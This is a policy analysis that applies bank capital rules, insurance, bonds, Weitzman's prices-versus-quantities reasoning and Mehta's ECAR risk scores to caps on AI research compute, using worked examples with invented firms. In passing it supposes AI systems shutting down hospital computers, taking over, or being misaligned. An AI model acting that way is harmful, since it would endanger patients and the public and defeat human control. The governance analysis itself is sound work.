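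American data support the same conclusion. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 large banks' estimates for loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same loan. The gap reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, which makes it less likely that weakly capitalised banks were simply more optimistic. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against.

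US regulators want to remove much of this discretion. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would abolish the largest banks' "advanced approaches", which rely on their internal models (Arnold & Porter, *Agencies Capital Proposals Seek to Reduce Regulatory Burden*, 2026). Banks could still use models for trading risk, with a standard method as a fallback. The Fed was preparing to finalise its new capital rules on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

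Researchers could catch the banks' errors because thousands of companies borrow every year and some default. They would have no comparable data to check whether an AI company had underestimated the chance of a catastrophe.

### A 3 percent limit on two AI companies

Suppose a regulator applied the Volcker formula to AI chips. Cedar, an invented company, has $10 billion of capital, and Elm, another, has $100 billion. Each may own chips worth up to 3 percent of its capital:

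maximum chips = 3% × capital ÷ value per chip

| Rule | Cedar's maximum | Elm's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent of capital, chips valued at $30,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 percent of capital, chips valued at $15,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Physical cap of 50,000 chips each | 50,000 | 50,000 |

A capital-based limit would let Elm own ten times as many chips as Cedar because Elm is ten times as rich. Such a limit makes sense for banks, since a loss that would ruin a small bank may barely hurt a large one. But 100,000 chips can do the same research whoever owns them. If a large research fleet is dangerous to the public, Elm's wealth helps only if it would pay for the damage or make Elm more careful.

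Halving the valuation doubles both limits, even though the chips are just as fast. A change in price does not affect the physical cap.

The actual Volcker Rule avoids part of this problem by counting what a bank paid for its fund stakes, not what they are worth today. Under that approach, if Cedar had bought 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and the price then halved, it would still be at its limit, while a newcomer with the same capital could buy 20,000. Cedar could nearly match the newcomer by selling its chips and buying again. It would lose $150 million on the sale, which would lower its limit slightly, and could then buy 19,700 chips at the new price.

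Historical cost works even worse for model weights, because a company's accounts usually show nothing for a model it trained itself. The Volcker Rule also limits a bank's share of each individual fund, and that test uses market value, or cost if nobody can determine a market value. A similar test for weights would probably have to use cost in most cases.

A company can also increase its limit by raising money. If investors put another $10 billion into Cedar, it would be allowed to own twice as many chips. The limit would loosen most during an investment boom, which is likely to be when companies are racing hardest, and it would tighten after losses. Tightening makes sense for a bank, because a bank with less capital is less able to absorb losses and ought to take less risk, but a developer's losses don't make its AI models more dangerous.

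Three percent would also be far too strict for today's companies. Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $35.7 billion, so Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion of capital to own them, more than the company was worth at the top of its November price range. A regulator would have to count rented chips too and choose a much higher percentage. There is no obvious way to choose it, whereas bank regulators can at least look at past losses.

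### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

The economist Steven Shavell analysed a basic weakness of legal liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. What it stands to gain from a precaution is

fall in the chance of an accident × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose an AI accident would cause $500 billion of damage and has a 1 percent chance of happening next year. A safeguard would halve that chance, and the company would be liable for the damage up to the amount it could pay.

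| Who decides | Most they could lose | Value of the safeguard to them |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Elm | $100 billion | $500 million |
| The public as a whole | $500 billion | $2.5 billion |

If the safeguard costs $200 million, Elm buys it and Cedar doesn't. This is the best argument for tying risky activity to capital, and it shows that letting richer companies do more isn't absurd. But if the safeguard costs $1 billion, neither company buys it, even though the public would see a net gain of $1.5 billion.

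The table also overstates both companies' ability to pay, because it assumes they would still have their money after the accident. Cedar may have spent its capital on chips, training and salaries, and a serious accident could make its models unsellable just when it has to pay victims. To make sure the money is available, a regulator would have to require each company to hold a reserve of safe assets, such as government bonds, that it can't spend on anything else. This differs from a bank's capital ratio, which doesn't require the bank to set cash aside.

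Some harms can't be put right with money. A fund could compensate a hospital whose computers an AI agent had shut down, but it couldn't bring back dead patients or reverse a takeover by an AI system. A reserve against such harms is useful only if it changes what the company does beforehand.

### Reserves, insurance and bonds

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, has proposed making AI companies hold reserves that rise with the risk that their models are misaligned, or pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Chatwell's illustrative reserves are 1 to 3 percent of revenue for narrow models whose outputs are mostly provable, 5 to 10 percent for general models that have passed outside testing, and 20 to 35 percent or more for highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can verify.

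A company with $20 billion of revenue from models in the riskiest class would have to hold $4 billion to $7 billion in reserve. If tying up each dollar costs 5 cents a year, the reserve costs $200 million to $350 million annually. Moving to the middle class would save $150 million to $250 million a year, which could pay for the $200 million safeguard that Cedar refused. Because the company pays for the reserve every year, it has this incentive to move whether or not the reserve would cover a catastrophe.

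One reader objected that people worried about AI mainly fear extinction and lost livelihoods, while bank rules deal with financial losses. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but replied that money is something policymakers can control. Chatwell also expects investors to place a lower value on companies that need large reserves, and thinks the rule would make developers more cautious but wouldn't end the race between them.

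The reserve's weakness is that it depends on revenue. A company could use its most capable model only for its own research, earn nothing from it directly and hold no reserve against it, yet a cap on automated research is meant to restrain that model. The percentages also depend on someone's judgment of how well aligned a model is, so they are open to the same self-serving bias as banks' estimates of loan defaults.

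Insurance brings in money from outside the company. If Cedar had to buy cover for the full $500 billion, a fair premium at a 1 percent risk would be $5 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save Cedar $2.5 billion a year, which equals the safeguard's value to the public. This incentive works only if the insurer can see the safeguard and lowers the premium for it. Otherwise, Cedar pays the same premium with or without the safeguard and has even less reason to take care.

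No single insurer could pay $500 billion, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Chatwell doubts that a market could keep such premiums up to date, because it would need people willing to sell protection against misalignment. US nuclear plants show how an industry can pool the risk. Each plant buys about $500 million of cover, and after a larger accident all the operators share the cost, up to roughly $16 billion in total. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety practices. But nuclear plants also need licences and have resident inspectors, so insurance has never been their main safeguard.

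A bond can solve the more limited problem of unpaid fines. In many US states, a mining company must post a bond before it digs, and gets the money back once it has restored the land. An AI company could likewise post a bond that it would lose if it broke its compute cap. If deterring a breach takes a $4 billion penalty, as in the earlier example of Alder's false report, a company with only $1 billion of assets can ignore three-quarters of the fine because it could never pay it. With a $4 billion bond, the regulator would already hold the full amount. But such a company may not be able to raise the bond, so the rule would probably keep it out of frontier research.

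Investors could also put up the money through a catastrophe bond, which pays them extra interest, but they lose their investment if a defined accident happens. At a 1 percent annual risk, a $10 billion bond would need about $100 million of extra interest a year. The rate would be a public estimate of the danger, though investors would have little more to base it on than anyone else.

### Risk weights without capital

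Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows the banks' idea of risk weights but does without the capital. The measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much harm a model could do if it were misaligned:

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute here includes an adjustment for better algorithms. Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1. A score of 1 for autonomy matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far, and a score of 1 for reach matches the most widely deployed one.

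Mehta's example is a research agent that about 400 people use inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has many tools and a lasting memory, but it can't release code on its own, so it scores 0.70 for autonomy. It scores only 0.15 for reach because outsiders can't use it, although other products do depend on software that it edits. The result is

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

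The company has disclosed too little for anyone to be sure of the scores. Autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25, which gives about 6.4 × 10^25. Mehta would use this higher figure, so that secrecy puts the company at a disadvantage. It places the model in the example's strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. The model also scores badly for independent testing and for behaving safely under pressure. The company would have to isolate it from most of the network, stop it from editing the shared software and pay for an outside evaluation before giving it more users or tools.

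ECAR needs no dollar values, and Mehta designed it for models that companies use internally, which Chatwell's reserve could miss. The difficulty is deciding who sets the scores. Mehta wants published tables that would lead any trained evaluator to the same answer. Companies would disclose their own score beside the standard one, and outside auditors could check both. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluate them. Neither has the legal power to demand such reports, and the scoring tables don't exist yet.

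The scores strongly affect the result because the formula multiplies them. If a company understated both by 25 percent, about as much as the German banks understated their default estimates, the cautious figure in the example would fall from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25, and the model would drop out of the strictest tier.

Another problem is that each model is measured against the industry's leaders, so its score can fall even if the model hasn't changed. If a rival released a model with twice the previous record for reach, the research agent's reach score would halve and the agent would drop out of the strictest tier. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry. That seems wrong for a limit on absolute danger, since every model could become more autonomous while all the autonomy scores stayed the same.

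Reach is also a doubtful measure of the risk from automated research, because an agent with 400 users could design a successor that millions of people use. Mehta partly deals with this by setting a minimum reach score for very capable models, but that minimum would have to be fairly high to make a difference.

Mehta acknowledges where the comparison with banking fails. Auditors can't total a developer's capabilities from a balance sheet, no market continually reprices its risk, and no central bank can step in after a disaster. Mehta also accepts that ratios and tiers could give false assurance, and wants to test them in exercises before relying on them. ECAR is a promising way to decide which models to inspect first, but it isn't yet reliable enough to determine how much compute a company may use.

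### When a cap beats a charge

A capital requirement works like a charge, because a company can always have more chips if it pays for more capital. Under the 3 percent limit, each extra $30,000 chip requires another $1 million of capital. If capital costs 5 cents a year more per dollar than borrowing, each extra chip adds $50,000 a year to the company's costs, roughly twice the annual cost of renting an H100.

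The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator should set a charge and when it should set a quantity in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If the regulator knew exactly what compute was worth to a company, either would do. It doesn't, so it will sometimes get the number wrong, and the two kinds of mistake have different costs. In a simple version with straight-line curves,

advantage of a charge = σ² × (b − d) ÷ 2b²

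Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the value of compute to the company. The value of an extra chip falls at rate b as the company gets more chips, and the harm from an extra chip rises at rate d. If the harm rises faster than the value falls, the result is negative and a cap is better.

Suppose the regulator thinks 300,000 H100-equivalents is the right amount of research compute. It can cap compute at that amount, or set a fee that should lead the company to choose it. Compute then turns out to be worth $4 billion more per 100,000 chips than the regulator thought, which raises the right amount to 400,000. In the steep case, each further 100,000 chips raises the harm from the next 100,000 by $3 billion and lowers their value by $1 billion. In the gentle case, it raises the harm by $1 billion and lowers the value by $3 billion.

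| Case | Right amount | Chips under the cap | Chips under the charge | Cost of the cap's error | Cost of the charge's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises steeply | 400,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 | $2 billion | $18 billion |
| Harm rises gently | 400,000 | 300,000 | 433,000 | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |

The cap is a little too tight whether harm rises gently or steeply. The charge works very well when harm rises gently, but when harm rises steeply, the company pays it and far exceeds the best level.

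The case for capping AI research is weaker if nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. People who favour caps tend to assume that marginal harm rises steeply, because a bit more compute could let AI start improving itself much faster. But if the danger is equally likely to start anywhere between 100,000 and a million chips, each extra chip in that range adds the same expected harm. The slope of marginal harm, Weitzman's d, is then zero, and a charge is better than a cap.

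The case for a cap rests more on how companies behave in a race. A company that believes the next training run will decide who wins may value its last chip almost as much as its first. Then b is close to zero, and harm has to rise only slightly faster for a cap to be better. A small error in the fee could also change the company's compute greatly. To set the fee, the regulator would need to put a price on catastrophe, but it could freeze research compute at its present level without doing so. A freeze might be too strict or too loose, but its effect wouldn't depend on how much a company was willing to pay.

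This reasoning applies only weakly to compute used to serve customers. The harm from that compute probably rises more gradually, so a charge or an insurance requirement would let companies keep the uses that people value most.

### Choosing and combining the rules

| Feature | Physical cap | Capital-based limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Chips or operations | Dollars of assets for each dollar of capital |
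| Need for valuation | None for chips | A value for every chip, lease and model, and a definition of capital |
| Cover for losses | None | At most the company's capital, and less if the accident makes its assets worthless |
| Gaming | Hiding chips or mislabelling research | Low valuations, low risk weights and arrangements that keep assets off the books |
| Effect on small firms | An equal cap leaves them room to grow, but a cap at past use holds them back | They get a lower limit and may find new capital harder to raise |

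Bank regulators don't choose between the two. When the Fed capped Wells Fargo's total assets, the bank still had to meet its ordinary capital ratios. An AI regulator could do the same by allowing each company the lower of two numbers:

research chips allowed = the smaller of (physical ceiling) and (reserve ÷ reserve required per chip)

With a ceiling of 300,000 chips and a required reserve of $10,000 per chip, a company that set aside $1 billion could use 100,000 chips for research. A company that set aside $10 billion could use a million under the reserve rule alone, but the ceiling would limit it to 300,000 however much it set aside. The reserve would pay for smaller accidents. Below the ceiling, the rules would still favour rich companies. Exempting each company's first 10,000 chips from the reserve requirement would help newcomers, provided that the regulator counted affiliates together.

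A regulator could also let safer models count for less against the physical cap, using scores like Mehta's, but it should then limit how much a company can gain from good scores. International bank rules set such a limit with a floor. A bank that uses its own risk models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. With the same floor, a company capped at 300,000 weighted chips could use at most about 414,000 real ones.

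Bonds fit most easily with a physical cap, because inspectors can establish a breach by counting chips, without proving harm. A company could post part of the maximum penalty in advance and get it back when the cap ended. The regulator could ask for a smaller bond from a company that chose a limit well below its ceiling. Pre-commitment otherwise gives AI companies no reason to choose a low limit.
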